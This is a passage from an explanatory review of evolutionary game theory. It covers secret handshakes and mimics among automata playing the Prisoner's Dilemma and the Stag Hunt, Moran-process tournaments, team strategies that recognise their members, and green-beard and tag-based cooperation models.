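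The same rule soon favours mimics. A signaller's offspring becomes a mimic if a mutation turns its cooperating state into a defecting one. The rest of the automaton stays the same, so the mimic inherits the whole handshake. Miller and colleagues observe that a more elaborate exchange of messages does not prevent this, because the mutation only has to change the final move. At their mutation rate, a population full of simple signallers should produce about one such mimic per generation.

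The first mimic gets 5 points from each signaller and has the highest score in the population. If further mutations don't disrupt its descendants, they can nearly double in number each generation and form a majority after about six. This fits the outbreaks' short average length of 4.5 generations. It also suggests that outbreaks are short largely because the mutation rate is high, since rarer mutations would give signallers more time before the first mimic appeared.

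Once the mimics have won, nearly everyone sends messages and then defects. Silent defectors gradually replace them, for the same reasons that silence was common at the start, and the cycle can begin again. In the simulation, the average length of conversations and the number of different conversations both rise sharply when an outbreak begins. They stay high for some time after cooperation has ended, as one would expect if the agents kept talking but had begun to defect.

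Miller and colleagues ran the model without selection to test whether mutation alone could explain the outbreaks. Cooperation then swung wildly from generation to generation and formed no distinct periods, so the outbreaks depend on selection. Almost all of them also coincided with a rapid rise in simple signallers, even though the count left out agents that exchanged several messages before cooperating. Some outbreaks seemed to break this pattern, but after a closer look the researchers classed them as variations on it. They did not run the more direct test of removing signallers to see whether the outbreaks stopped.

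### More states and more messages

To see how the agents' abilities affect cooperation, Miller and colleagues tried six sizes of automaton, from 3 to 12 states, with one to four different messages. They ran each of the 24 combinations 20 times for 5,000 generations, which makes 480 runs. They then fitted an equation to the number of outbreaks per thousand generations, with *S* for the number of states and *T* for the number of messages:

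outbreaks = −8.22 + 2.45*S* + 2.30*T* + 0.23*ST* − 0.13*S*² − 0.46*T*²

The equation accounts for about 91 percent of the variation between runs. Similar equations describe how long outbreaks last and in how many generations at least a tenth of games end in mutual cooperation. The table gives their values for the main experiment's settings and for the largest automata with the most messages.

| | 4 states, 2 messages | 12 states, 4 messages |
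|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks per 1,000 generations | 4.1 | 15.3 |
| Average length in generations | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Cooperative generations per 1,000 | 19 | 112 |

The gain comes mostly from cooperation breaking out more often rather than lasting longer. Even at the larger setting, agents cooperate in fewer than one game in ten in about 89 percent of generations. Automata with only two states never sustained cooperation. A signaller needs three states, one to send a message, one to cooperate and one to defect.

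Miller and colleagues suspect that larger automata can develop longer handshakes, of two or three messages, which are harder to mimic because a mutation is more likely to damage something else the mimic needs. They also saw larger automata trap mimics in self-destructive behaviour. In addition, they saw populations with several routes to cooperation at once, so that a mimic of one route did not ruin the others.

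Part of the effect may have a simpler cause. Each mutation changes one randomly chosen state, so it changes a given cooperating state a third as often in a twelve-state automaton as in a four-state one. That would delay the mimics even if the handshake were just as short and simple.

### A game in which mimics don't pay

Robson's argument implies that signalling should have a much more lasting effect when nobody gains by abandoning the better outcome. Miller and Moser (2003), in *Communication and Coordination*, tested this by having the same kind of automata play a Stag Hunt, in which each player chooses between Stag, which scores well only if the partner also chooses it, and Hare, which is safer. The table shows a player's points in the version they studied most closely.

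| | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Stag** | 20 | 10 |
| **Player plays Hare** | 18.5 | 12 |

Each player does best by matching the other's move, whether Stag or Hare. Miller and Moser show that without signals, Stag players outscore Hare players only if they make up more than 2/(22 − *C*) of the population, where *C* is a Hare player's payoff against a Stag player. When *C* is 18.5, that share is about 57 percent, far too large to arise easily by chance. A signaller that plays Stag with other signallers and Hare with everyone else avoids this problem, because it never scores less than the Hare players around it.

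Miller and Moser ran populations of 30 agents for a million generations at each setting. They counted a generation as Stag if more than 60 percent of its games ended with both players choosing Stag.

| States | Messages | Share of generations counted as Stag |
|---|---|---|
| – | none | 0% |
| 2 | 1, 2 or 4 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 67.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 96.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 90.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 99.4% |

In the Stag Hunt, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, communication helped only automata with at least three states, but the better outcome lasted far longer. With four states and two messages, periods of Stag averaged almost 17,000 generations, disregarding brief lapses, while outbreaks of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma averaged 4.5. The populations differed in size, but the mutation rates were equally high, so frequent mutation does not always make the gains from signalling brief. A mimic in the Stag Hunt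 gets 18.5 points by playing Hare against a signaller, but would get 20 by playing Stag.

Signallers, agents that sent a message and could end up playing either move, were common only during the change from Hare to Stag. In populations with three states and two messages, their share was normally about 5 percent. It rose to 25 percent just before the change and to 61 percent as Stag took hold, then fell back to 8 percent, although signallers scored no worse than other agents. Miller and Moser attribute the fall to mutation. A single mutation turns about 36 percent of signallers into some other type, and once everyone plays Stag, selection no longer favours the ability to tell partners apart.

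Miller and Moser also ran the experiment that was missing from the Prisoner's Dilemma study. Whenever a signaller appeared, they replaced it with a random agent of another type. The population then never switched from Hare to Stag. This is strong evidence that signallers start the transition, even though few of them remain after it.

Even with signalling, populations spend almost all their time at Hare once *C* rises much above 19, whatever their states and messages. The required share of Stag players is then above two thirds, so a modest number of Hare players produced by mutation can tip the population back to Hare.

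A long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can resemble either the Stag Hunt or the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on how a code machine reacts to a defection after the code. If it then defects permanently, mimicry brings no advantage, and the payoffs between code machines and Always Defect rank as they do in the Stag Hunt. If it keeps cooperating, cooperation is as vulnerable as in the one-shot game.

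## What handshakes win in tournaments and small populations

Among defectors, a code machine scores almost as well as its neighbours, but among Tit-for-Tat players it scores very badly, so its prospects depend on which strategies it meets. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, tested handshakes against a much wider range of strategies. They used 164 from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The library's strategies range from Tit-for-Tat and Grim to neural networks, and a few open with a handshake. Knight and colleagues tested all 13,366 pairs of strategies in populations of 2 to 14 agents and measured how often each strategy took over.

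### The Moran process

These populations changed by a Moran process. In each step, every agent plays all the others. One agent then reproduces, with a chance proportional to its total score, and its copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. There is no mutation, so one strategy eventually fills the whole population.

The fixation probability follows from the scores. Suppose that a population of *N* agents contains *i* newcomers, and that residents average γᵢ times as many points as newcomers do. The newcomers then lose a place γᵢ times as often as they gain one, and a single newcomer takes over with probability

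*x*₁ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃ + …)

where the last term multiplies all *N* − 1 ratios. If the two strategies always score the same, every ratio is 1 and the formula gives the neutral value, 1/*N*.

For example, suppose a machine with the two-move code C D joins two Tit-for-Tat players in 100-round games. The machine earns 106 points against each of them. The Tit-for-Tat players average 200.5 points per game, since each earns 101 against the machine and 300 against the other, so γ₁ is 1.89. If a second machine replaces one of the Tit-for-Tat players, the machines average 202 points per game and the remaining Tit-for-Tat player averages 101, so γ₂ is 0.5. The first machine's chance of taking over is therefore 1/(1 + 1.89 + 0.95), or 26 percent, somewhat below the neutral 33 percent. Against 13 Tit-for-Tat players, its chance is only 0.6 percent, compared with a neutral 7.1 percent, because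 machines don't outscore Tit-for-Tat players until there are seven of them.

The formula assumes that a given pairing always produces the same scores. It matched the simulations only for strategies that make no random choices, so Knight and colleagues based their results on simulated matches.

### Handshakes that nobody programmed

Knight and colleagues also trained three new finite automata, TF1, TF2 and TF3, to do well in the Moran process. An evolutionary algorithm altered candidate automata and kept those with the highest average chance of taking over the population. Each trial started with a population split evenly between the candidate and one opponent, chosen from 150 library strategies. Training took fewer than 50 generations, and the procedure did not reward recognition directly.

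TF1 has 16 states and opens with C C D. If its partner does the same, TF1 keeps cooperating, though it responds if the partner later defects. Prober 4 is the only other strategy in the study that ever gets TF1 to cooperate, and that takes about 20 rounds.

TF2 also has 16 states and always opens with C D. Two copies play C D D and then cooperate from the fourth round on. This handshake is less exclusive than TF1's. Two library strategies, Fortress3 and Fortress4, use a similar handshake and so gain TF2's cooperation, and a few forgiving strategies sometimes restore cooperation with it after a failed handshake.

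TF3 has eight states and no handshake. It cooperates with any partner that cooperates, tolerates a few defections and then defects for the rest of the game. Of the three, Knight and colleagues trained only TF3 with noise, which flipped 1 percent of moves. Noise is a plausible reason for the missing handshake, since one flipped move in the opening can make two copies treat each other as strangers. But TF3 also had half as many states as the other two and trained in a population of 8 agents instead of 10 or 12. With one automaton per setting, the experiment can't separate these causes.

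Knight and colleagues attribute the handshakes to the training goal, because automata trained to maximise their total score in tournaments do not seem to have any. TF3 shows that the training goal does not always produce a handshake. The starting mix of players probably helped handshakes evolve too. In a population of seven C D machines and seven Tit-for-Tat players, the machines average 194.6 points and the Tit-for-Tat players 192.8, so the handshake does not put the machines at a disadvantage. It would have been a severe disadvantage if each trial had started with a single candidate.

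Two copies of TF1 lose only 2 points to their evolved code in a whole game, and two copies of TF2 lose only 4. Neither code starts with a defection, which some strategies in the library punish harshly.

### Good invaders and good resisters

Knight and colleagues ranked the strategies by how often a single agent using one takes over a population of another strategy, and separately by how often a population using one withstands a single invader. The table lists the top strategies for populations of 14, with results averaged over all opponents.

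| Rank | Best invaders | Takes over | Best resisters | Withstands invader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolved FSM 16 | 21.0% | Collective Strategy | 99.8% |
| 2 | PSO Gambler 2_2_2 | 20.4% | TF1 | 99.7% |
| 3 | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 20.1% | TF2 | 99.5% |
| 4 | Evolved ANN | 20.1% | Predator | 99.4% |
| 5 | Evolved ANN 5 | 20.0% | Prober 4 | 98.6% |
| | *Neutral value* | 7.1% | *Neutral value* | 92.9% |

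The five best invaders are an automaton, two lookup-table strategies, and two neural networks, all trained to score well in tournaments. Strategies trained this way typically retaliate but don't defect first. The three best resisters all use handshakes. Prober 4 opens with a fixed sequence of 20 moves, which works as a rough handshake.

The payoffs explain the split, because a single invader plays only against strangers and so needs to score well with them. If the residents are Tit-for-Tat players, a newcomer that never defects first earns 300 points from each of them, the same as they earn from one another, and has the neutral 7.1 percent chance of taking over. The C D machine earns 106 points from each and has a 0.6 percent chance.

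A resident facing one invader in a population of 14 plays 12 of its 13 games against copies. Almost any cooperative strategy does well in those games, so keeping the invader out depends on how little it earns. A single C D machine invading Tit-for-Tat players succeeds about once in 200 attempts, as does a single Tit-for-Tat player invading C D machines. But if the invader is another strategy that never defects first, Tit-for-Tat players cooperate with it throughout and it takes over in 7.1 percent of attempts, while C D machines shut it out. On average, an invader displaces Grim 4.1 percent of the time and Collective Strategy 0.16 percent.

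Population size matters more for invading than for resisting. In populations of three, Collective Strategy is the best invader as well as the best resister, with a 44.8 percent chance of taking over, compared with 33.3 percent for a neutral invader. Once an invader has one copy in a population of three, it plays half its games against that copy. In populations of 14, Collective Strategy drops to 23rd as an invader, TF2 ranks 30th and TF1 46th, while TF3, which has no handshake, ranks 16th. A handshake does not rule out successful invasion, however, since Fortress4 has one and ranks 15th, with an 18.5 percent chance of taking over.

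In populations of two, neither agent has a copy to play, and the winner is usually whichever scores higher in their single match. Always Defect ranks second in these populations, but 101st when it invades a group of 13 residents.

These averages depend on which strategies people happened to write for the library. Handshakes would look better as invaders if it contained more defectors, and worse if it contained more Tit-for-Tat variants. The difference between the two roles is more reliable than the exact ranks, because it follows from which partners an agent meets at each stage.

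An agent that could tell how common its copies were might combine the two roles, cooperating widely while rare and excluding strangers once common. *The Art of War* (Lee, Harper and Fryer, 2014) describes an "information player" that behaves much like this. It spends its first ten rounds with each partner choosing the moves that reveal most about the partner's strategy. A copy would choose the same moves, so the player can also use them to recognise its own kind. When 5 percent of moves came out wrong, it checked whether errors alone could explain any mismatches. Against the opponent hardest to tell from a copy, ten rounds let it identify 97 of 99 residents as strangers while still recognising a copy 90 percent of the time.

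Lee and colleagues tested a single information player against each of six other strategies in populations of 100. It was always more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, from about twice as likely against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one, to 58 times as likely against Always Cooperate. None of the six ever invaded it. But the information player could remember each partner from one game to the next because every agent carried a number, an advantage that automata in the other models lack. Its six opponents based their moves only on the previous round, so none of them could have learned to imitate its opening.

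### A handshake with a check

Jiawei Li and Graham Kendall introduced Collective Strategy in *A strategy with novel evolutionary features for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2009), after strategies that identified their partners by a set sequence of moves had won recent tournaments. Collective Strategy cooperates on the first move and defects on the second. If its partner has played the same two moves, it cooperates until the partner defects again, then defects for the rest of the game. Otherwise, it defects from the third move on.

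The library also contains a strategy called Handshake, which, unlike Collective Strategy, never stops cooperating with a partner that has passed its test. In populations of 14, Handshake withstands a single invader 98.1 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent for Collective Strategy. Invaders displace Handshake about twelve times as often. Always losing to three more of its 163 opponents would produce a gap this large, so a few strategies that happen to pass the test and then exploit Handshake could account for the whole difference.

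In 100 rounds against Handshake, a mimic that plays C D and then always defects earns 494 points, while two copies of Handshake playing each other earn 298 each. Against Collective Strategy, the mimic gets 4 points in the first two rounds, 5 in round 3 and 1 in each of the remaining 97, for a total of 106. A one-shot game has no later rounds in which to punish a mimic, so signals in that game protect cooperation only briefly.

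Drift can get around the check as well. Handshake and Collective Strategy cooperate fully with each other from round 3 on, so Handshake can become common by luck in a population of Collective Strategy, and a mimic can then exploit Handshake. García and van Veelen describe this kind of indirect invasion. Knight and colleagues could not have observed it, because each of their populations had only two strategies and no mutation. In a follow-up, *Collective Behavior and Kin Selection in Evolutionary IPD*, Li and Kendall accept that no strategy in the repeated game is evolutionarily stable when later rounds matter enough, and argue only that some strategies are stronger than others.

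### Extortioners that spare each other

Recognition can also help strategies that beat strangers but do badly against their own copies. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described "zero-determinant" strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Such a strategy cooperates with a probability that depends only on what both players did in the previous round. With the right probabilities, it can fix its partner's long-run average payoff, whatever the partner does. An extortionate version ensures that its gain over the mutual-defection payoff is always, say, three times its partner's. A partner that maximises its own score against this version averages 1.91 points per round, and the extortioner averages 3.73.

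Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, showed why extortion fails in a population. Two extortioners end up defecting against each other, and each gets 1 point per round. A mutant that accepts extortion gets 1.91 points per round against an extortioner, so it spreads even though it loses every match against them. Knight and colleagues' results fit this argument. The extortionate strategy ZD-Extort-4 was the 16th best invader in populations of two, where it never met a copy, but the 145th best in populations of 14.

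Adami and Hintze then considered a zero-determinant strategy whose players recognise each other. Their example fixes its partner's payoff at 2 points per round instead of extorting. Without recognition, it loses to Always Defect, because both strategies earn 2 points against zero-determinant players, but against Always Defect the zero-determinant strategy earns only 0.75 points and Always Defect earns 1. If the zero-determinant players can recognise each other and cooperate, they earn 3 points each when they meet, and they win whenever they make up more than 20 percent of the population.

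The advantage shrinks when opponents also learn to recognise their own kind. If opponents cooperate with each other and defect against the zero-determinant players, those players keep their advantage only when they make up more than 9/13 of the population, about 69 percent. Adami and Hintze conclude that an advantage based on recognition is bound to be short-lived, because opponents can evolve the same ability or imitate the signal. They calculated the effect of opponents recognising their own kind, but did not simulate how soon recognition or imitation would evolve, so they did not measure how long the advantage would last.

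### Teams built to win

The tournaments that prompted Li and Kendall's work were twentieth-anniversary versions of Axelrod's, held in 2004 and 2005. Researchers could now enter several programs, and random errors changed some moves. A group at the University of Southampton entered teams of programs that recognised one another, and won the noisy tournament both times. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes their method.

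Each program opened with a sequence of moves agreed in advance. Unlike a code machine, it finished the sequence whatever its partner did and only then compared the moves. Ordinary team members cooperated with each other for the rest of the game and defected against outsiders. When a member recognised the team's leader, it kept cooperating while the leader kept defecting, so the leader earned 5 points per round and the member nothing. The leader cooperated twice with outsiders and then played Tit-for-Tat. The code therefore identified teammates, even though they did not all run the same strategy.

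Random errors made it harder for teammates to recognise each other. The team used one code for the leader and another for the members, so an outsider playing random moves had a 2/2ᴸ chance of matching one of them, where *L* is the number of moves in each code. Longer codes reduced this risk but made an error during the exchange more likely. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, two teammates both play their codes correctly with probability (1 − ε)²ᴸ. For a seven-move code and a 10 percent error rate, that is only 23 percent. In test tournaments against 18 standard strategies, codes of about seven moves worked best without errors, and codes of three moves worked best with them.

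Rogers and colleagues realised that engineers had already solved this problem for messages sent over unreliable channels. An error-correcting code turns a short word into a longer, redundant message, so the receiver can recover the word even if a few symbols are wrong. The table compares the options when a tenth of all moves go wrong.

| Code | Moves | Outsiders told apart | Teammates recognised |
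|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 75% | 53% |
| Hamming code, corrects one error | 7 | 88% | 72% |
| Two Hamming blocks, one error in each | 14 | 99% | 53% |
| BCH code, corrects three errors | 15 | 94% | 89% |

The BCH code uses the most moves, but games in these tests lasted 200 rounds, long enough to make it worthwhile. With this code and five team players in the field, the leader averaged 2.57 points per round and the best outsider 2.22. The leader plays Tit-for-Tat against outsiders, and Tit-for-Tat averaged 2.25 in the same field without a team.

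The ordinary members averaged about 2.29 points, more than any outsider. Noise kept breaking down cooperation among the other strategies, because each accidental defection could provoke retaliation. Members that had recognised each other could ignore occasional errors, and they gained more from this than they gave up to the leader. In tournaments without noise, team members that sacrifice themselves generally finish low.

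In 2004, the Southampton group entered four teams of 28 programs that used the seven-move Hamming code. One of its leaders won, scoring 13 percent more than the best competitor from outside the group. The following year, each institution could enter only 20 programs, and many more researchers entered teams. The Southampton leader, now using the BCH code, won the noisy tournament by 5 percent. Other teams that had done well in the noise-free event did poorly in the noisy one.

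To guard against mimics, members also began to defect against a supposed fellow member if it defected more often than noise could explain. This check could not protect them from an outsider that gave the leader's code, because the leader was supposed to defect. Rogers and colleagues thought this risk was very small because each pair of programs met only once, which left outsiders little chance to learn the code.

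A team needs only one high scorer to win a tournament, so it can sacrifice its other members. Evolution usually removes agents that sacrifice themselves. Rogers and colleagues therefore also ran an "ecological" version, in which higher scorers filled the next generation until only one player's copies remained. A team of five won 94 percent of these runs. In another version, which eliminated the lowest scorer after each round of games, it won 55 percent.

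Neither version allowed mutation, which could have produced a member that knew both codes but refused to let the leader exploit it. Such a member would have kept all the benefits of recognition without its main drawback. Rogers and colleagues left for future work the question of how teammates might exploit each other.

### Could group strategies evolve?

The success of these teams led Philip Hingston, a computer scientist at Edith Cowan University in Australia, to ask how group strategies would fare in evolution. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma for Species* (2009), he had species compete, each with its own fixed strategy. In some cases, a simple strategy of cooperating with its own species and defecting against all others outperformed Tit-for-Tat. In *Evolving Group Strategies for IPD* (2010), he let the strategies mutate. The program gave each agent its partner's species, so agents did not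 need to signal their membership and could not fake it.

Each population started with 50 agents from each of two species. In the first experiment, an agent had one fixed move for its own species and one for the other species, whatever its partner did. Cooperation stayed at about 5 percent, roughly what the 5 percent mutation rate would maintain by itself. A mutant that cooperates with its own species in a population of defectors loses 1 point per round and gives its partner 4. The species gains overall, but selection still removes the mutant because the partners it helps are defectors. A reliable signal of common descent is therefore not enough to support cooperation if defectors carry it too.

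In the second experiment, agents could respond to the previous round, using separate rules for partners of each species. Cooperation now evolved, and in almost every run one species died out before generation 200, which surprised Hingston. He had first run an otherwise identical experiment in which agents ignored their partner's species. One species died out in only five of those ten runs, even though they lasted 1,000 generations.

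The winning species came to dominate without constantly defecting against the other. By about generation 40, it made up 90 percent of the population on average, and its members cooperated in about 80 percent of moves with each other and about 70 percent with the other species. Hingston suggests that whichever species was slightly larger after about ten generations evolved cooperation among its own members a little faster and then extended its lead.

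## Inherited markers: tags and green beards

Hingston's species labels did not secure cooperation by themselves, because defectors carried them too. A green beard avoids this problem if the gene that produces the marker also makes its carriers help others that have the marker. W. D. Hamilton described such a gene in 1964, and Richard Dawkins named the idea in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by imagining the marker as a green beard.

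### A beard without the help

Gardner and West's calculation assumes that everyone with a beard helps, but a mutation that keeps the beard and drops the help produces a mimic. Let helpers make up a share *p* of a large population, mimics a share *q* and individuals without beards the rest. If everyone has one random chance to give help and one to receive it, the average scores are:

- helper: *bp* − *c*(*p* + *q*)
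- mimic: *bp*
- no beard: 0

Mimics outscore helpers by *c*(*p* + *q*) in any mixture, so mimics replace helpers, just as mimics of a message code do in a one-shot game. But helpers still do better than individuals without beards as long as *q*/*p* is below (*b* − *c*)/*c*. If *c* = 0.1 and *b* = 1, that holds until mimics outnumber helpers nine to one. A beard can therefore keep spreading while the help that made it useful disappears.

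In some organisms, the marker and the help are hard to separate. McAvity, Bristow and colleagues (2011), in *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*, give the example of a social amoeba whose cells favour other carriers of a gene called csA. Recognition and help both come from one protein, which makes the cells stick together, so a mutation that disables it removes both. National Geographic's *Green beards, flocs of yeast and the evolution of cooperation* describes a similar gene in yeast, FLO1.

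### Helping whoever looks similar

Markers such as accents or hats have no built-in connection with helping. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, asked whether agents could still cooperate by helping those who resemble them. Their simulation works as follows:

1. Each of 100 agents has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance *T* of zero or more. Both are random at the start.
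2. In each generation, every agent gets three chances to donate, each time to a randomly chosen agent. It donates if the other agent's tag differs from its own by no more than *T*. A donation costs the donor 0.1 points and gives the recipient 1.
3. The computer compares each agent with another one at random and gives an offspring to whichever has the higher score. The best agent can expect two offspring, the median agent one and the worst none.
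4. Offspring inherit both traits. One in ten gets a new random tag, and one in ten gets a slightly different tolerance. The computer resets any tolerance below zero to zero.

The agents rarely met twice and remembered nothing, so they couldn't retaliate or build a reputation. Even so, they took 73.6 percent of their chances to donate, averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each.

At first, agents donate widely because their tolerances average 0.5. Less tolerant agents receive about as much as the others and give less, so they spread. By generation 70 of one typical run, the average tolerance had fallen to 0.02 and the donation rate from 67 to 43 percent. By chance, a few agents had nearly the same tag. They helped one another and multiplied until 75 to 80 percent of the population belonged to one cluster of similar tags.

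The descendants of a less tolerant mutant eventually replace such a cluster. Suppose 80 agents have tag 0.40 and tolerance 0.02, and a mutant appears with tag 0.41 and tolerance 0.005. The mutant is within the cluster's range, so it receives about 2.4 points per generation, but it gives nothing back because tag 0.40 is outside its range. Cluster members also receive about 2.4 points, but lose about 0.24 by donating. The mutant's descendants therefore multiply, and donations fall as they replace the cluster. The descendants inherit the same tag and so help each other, and the donation rate recovers as their numbers grow.

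Riolo and colleagues found that 79 percent of the agents in a newly dominant cluster had exactly the same tag, and 97 percent did ten generations later. The clusters therefore consist largely of relatives, although the agents have no information about their ancestry.

The result depends heavily on how often agents meet and how much helping costs. The first table shows donation rates at a cost of 0.1.

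| Chances to donate per generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation rate | 2.1% | 4.3% | 73.6% | 76.8% | 78.7% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

The second shows them for three chances per generation.

| Cost of donating | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation rate | 73.7% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 73.5% | 60.1% | 24.7% | 2.2% |

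With only one or two chances per generation, too few agents find a similar partner for a cluster to form. The way agents reproduce also matters. When the probability of copying a better agent grew with the difference in score, a single chance per generation was enough for a donation rate of 49 percent.

### Could agents refuse to help their own kind?

In this model, two agents with the same tag always donate to each other, because their tags differ by zero and no tolerance can be lower than zero. In *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, Roberts and Sherratt (2002) argued that this rule, rather than evolution, produced the cooperation. Since up to 97 percent of the agents in a cluster had identical tags, most of them could not defect against each other.

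Roberts and Sherratt repeated the simulation but let tolerance fall very slightly below zero, which made an agent refuse everyone, including agents with its own tag. The donation rate dropped from 73.6 to 1.48 percent. Agents with the same tag now faced an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and those that accepted donations without giving any took over.

In their reply, Riolo and colleagues confirmed this result but objected that the new version produced refusers too readily. The objection has some merit, because in a cluster of 80 agents with a tolerance of 0.010, the average for a newly dominant cluster, mutation would produce more than one refuser per generation. When Riolo and colleagues made refusal a separate inherited trait, cooperation emerged again. How much emerged depended on how often refusers arose, how many chances agents had to donate and how much each donation took from the donor.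 The reply does not report donation rates for these versions, so it does not show how much cooperation survives.

Riolo and colleagues agreed that refusers can invade any cooperative cluster, but a cluster with another tag and more reliable helpers can then grow. Cooperation can therefore be common on average in the whole population even though no cluster lasts, much as in Wiseman and Yilankaya's cycles of handshakes.

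### Why tolerance comes in waves

In the original model, clusters became dominant with an average tolerance of 0.010 and had reached 0.027 by the time they fell. Traulsen and Schuster, in *A minimal model for tag-based cooperation*, explained this rise with a version that has only two tags, red and blue, and two levels of tolerance. Tolerant agents help everyone, and intolerant agents help only their own colour. Both partners can help in the same meeting. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1, the row player's payoffs are:

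| | Tolerant red | Tolerant blue | Intolerant red | Intolerant blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tolerant red** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| **Tolerant blue** | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Intolerant red** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Intolerant blue** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

If everyone is red, tolerant and intolerant agents both earn 0.9, so selection favours neither. A lone intolerant blue agent gets 1 from each tolerant red agent and nothing from intolerant ones. It can therefore invade once more than 90 percent of the reds are tolerant. In general, the tolerant share must exceed 1 − *c*/*b*. The blue agents then take over, and the process can start again with the colours reversed.

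Tolerance has to rise above the threshold before a wave can start. Traulsen and Schuster found that the population settles permanently on one colour unless mutation makes intolerant agents tolerant more often than it makes tolerant agents intolerant. When it does, the frequency of the waves increases in proportion to this bias.

In Riolo and colleagues' model, the bias comes from resetting negative tolerances to zero, which blocks some downward changes. When Traulsen and Schuster reran that model, 50.0 percent of tolerance mutations raised the value and 39.8 percent lowered it. The waves therefore depend on a detail of the program. Riolo and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen in nature, because a population may lose its ability to tell markers apart while nothing selects for that ability.

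### Helpers under a new colour

In Traulsen and Schuster's model, agents of the same colour still have to help each other, so the model doesn't meet Roberts and Sherratt's objection. Jansen and van Baalen removed this requirement in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics* (2006). Their agents either help partners with the same beard colour or help nobody. If colour and behaviour are always inherited together, the population is unstable and loses its helpers. If the two are only loosely linked, many colours coexist and helping persists, even when the population has little spatial structure.

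A loose link between colour and helping lets helpers escape mimics, because mimics can exploit only helpers of their own colour and a helper's offspring occasionally has a different one. This seems to contradict the green-beard argument, in which the marker is useful because it is tied to helping. Suppose that 60 percent of a well-mixed population is red and only one red agent in twenty still helps. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1, a red mimic averages 0.03 points per meeting. If another 5 percent of the population is blue and all the blue agents help, they average 0.045, so they spread even though most red agents are mimics.

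Blue will attract mimics too, so helpers must keep appearing in new colours. The link between colour and behaviour can't be too loose either, because colour wouldn't predict behaviour if every generation reshuffled them. McAvity and colleagues report that cooperation in Jansen and van Baalen's model increases with the number of colours.

In *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity*, Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008) calculated how large the benefit of help has to be when agents can change markers in this way and have no fixed neighbours. Each agent's marker, or phenotype, is a whole number. An offspring's number is one higher than its parent's with probability *v*, one lower with probability *v*, and otherwise the same. With a separate probability *u*, the offspring takes up cooperation or defection at random. Cooperators help only agents with the same number as themselves, and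 defectors help nobody.

The calculation uses three probabilities:

- *z*: two random agents have the same phenotype.
- *g*: two random agents have the same phenotype and the same strategy.
- *h*: two random agents have the same phenotype, and a third has the same strategy as one of them.

When payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run if

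*bg* − *cz* > (*b* − *c*)*h*

In a large population of *N* agents in which phenotypes mutate often and strategies rarely, *g* is *z*(1 − *Nu*/2) and *h* is *z*(1 − *Nu*(2 + √3)/4). Substituting these values cancels *z* and leaves (*b* − *c*)(2 + √3) > 2*b*, which is the same as

*b*/*c* > 1 + 2/√3 ≈ 2.15

The recipient must therefore gain a little more than twice what the helper loses. If a strategy mutation occurs somewhere in the population every other generation on average, this rises to about 2.57 times. Agents with the same phenotype tend to share a strategy because they tend to have a recent common ancestor, but frequent strategy mutations weaken this association. In Roberts and Sherratt's simulation, by contrast, tags and tolerances mutated equally often.

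Cooperators can be in the majority here without helping much. Antal and colleagues give the probability that two agents share a phenotype as 1/√(8*Nv*). With 10,000 agents and *v* = 0.25, that is 0.7 percent, so even a population of only cooperators would help in fewer than one meeting in a hundred.

In other models, each agent has several markers. Bavik, Mehta and Weissman (2023) found in *50 shades of greenbeard* that helping persists robustly when agents compare several traits instead of one. In *Phenotype affinity mediated interactions can facilitate the evolution of cooperation*, Wu, Fu and Wang (2018) model agents that choose how many traits to display, with each displayed trait reducing their payoff. Two agents are more likely to play a Prisoner's Dilemma if they have more displayed traits in common. When the reduction per trait is almost zero, defectors display many traits and so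 meet more cooperators to exploit. When it is larger, cooperators that display very few traits do best. They seldom play each other, but they play defectors even less often.

### Markers among neighbours

In the model of McAvity and colleagues, agents live on a grid, play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with their eight neighbours and compete with them to reproduce. Each agent has a tag and, for each possible tag, an instruction to cooperate or not with partners that have it. Agents never check their own tag. When a cooperator loses less than a quarter of what its partner gains, about 90 percent of agents cooperate, even if everyone has the same tag. Neighbours are usually relatives, so much of the help goes to copies because of location alone.

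Tags make more difference when cooperating costs more. When the cost is more than half the benefit, cooperation disappears with one, two or four tags. With eight tags, it is high on average but varies greatly between runs. The surviving agents cooperate only with partners that have the same tag, although no agent can compare its own tag with its partner's. Their instructions match their tag because they inherited both from the same local ancestors.

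Tags do not always lead to this kind of favouritism. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, December 2025) models agents on a grid where some places are permanently uninhabitable. Agents can cooperate with everyone, with their own tag, with other tags or with nobody, and they imitate more successful partners. Having many tags in the population helped agents that cooperated with everyone and suppressed those that favoured their own tag. This happened only when cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by a small amount and the uninhabitable places were scattered or moderately clustered.

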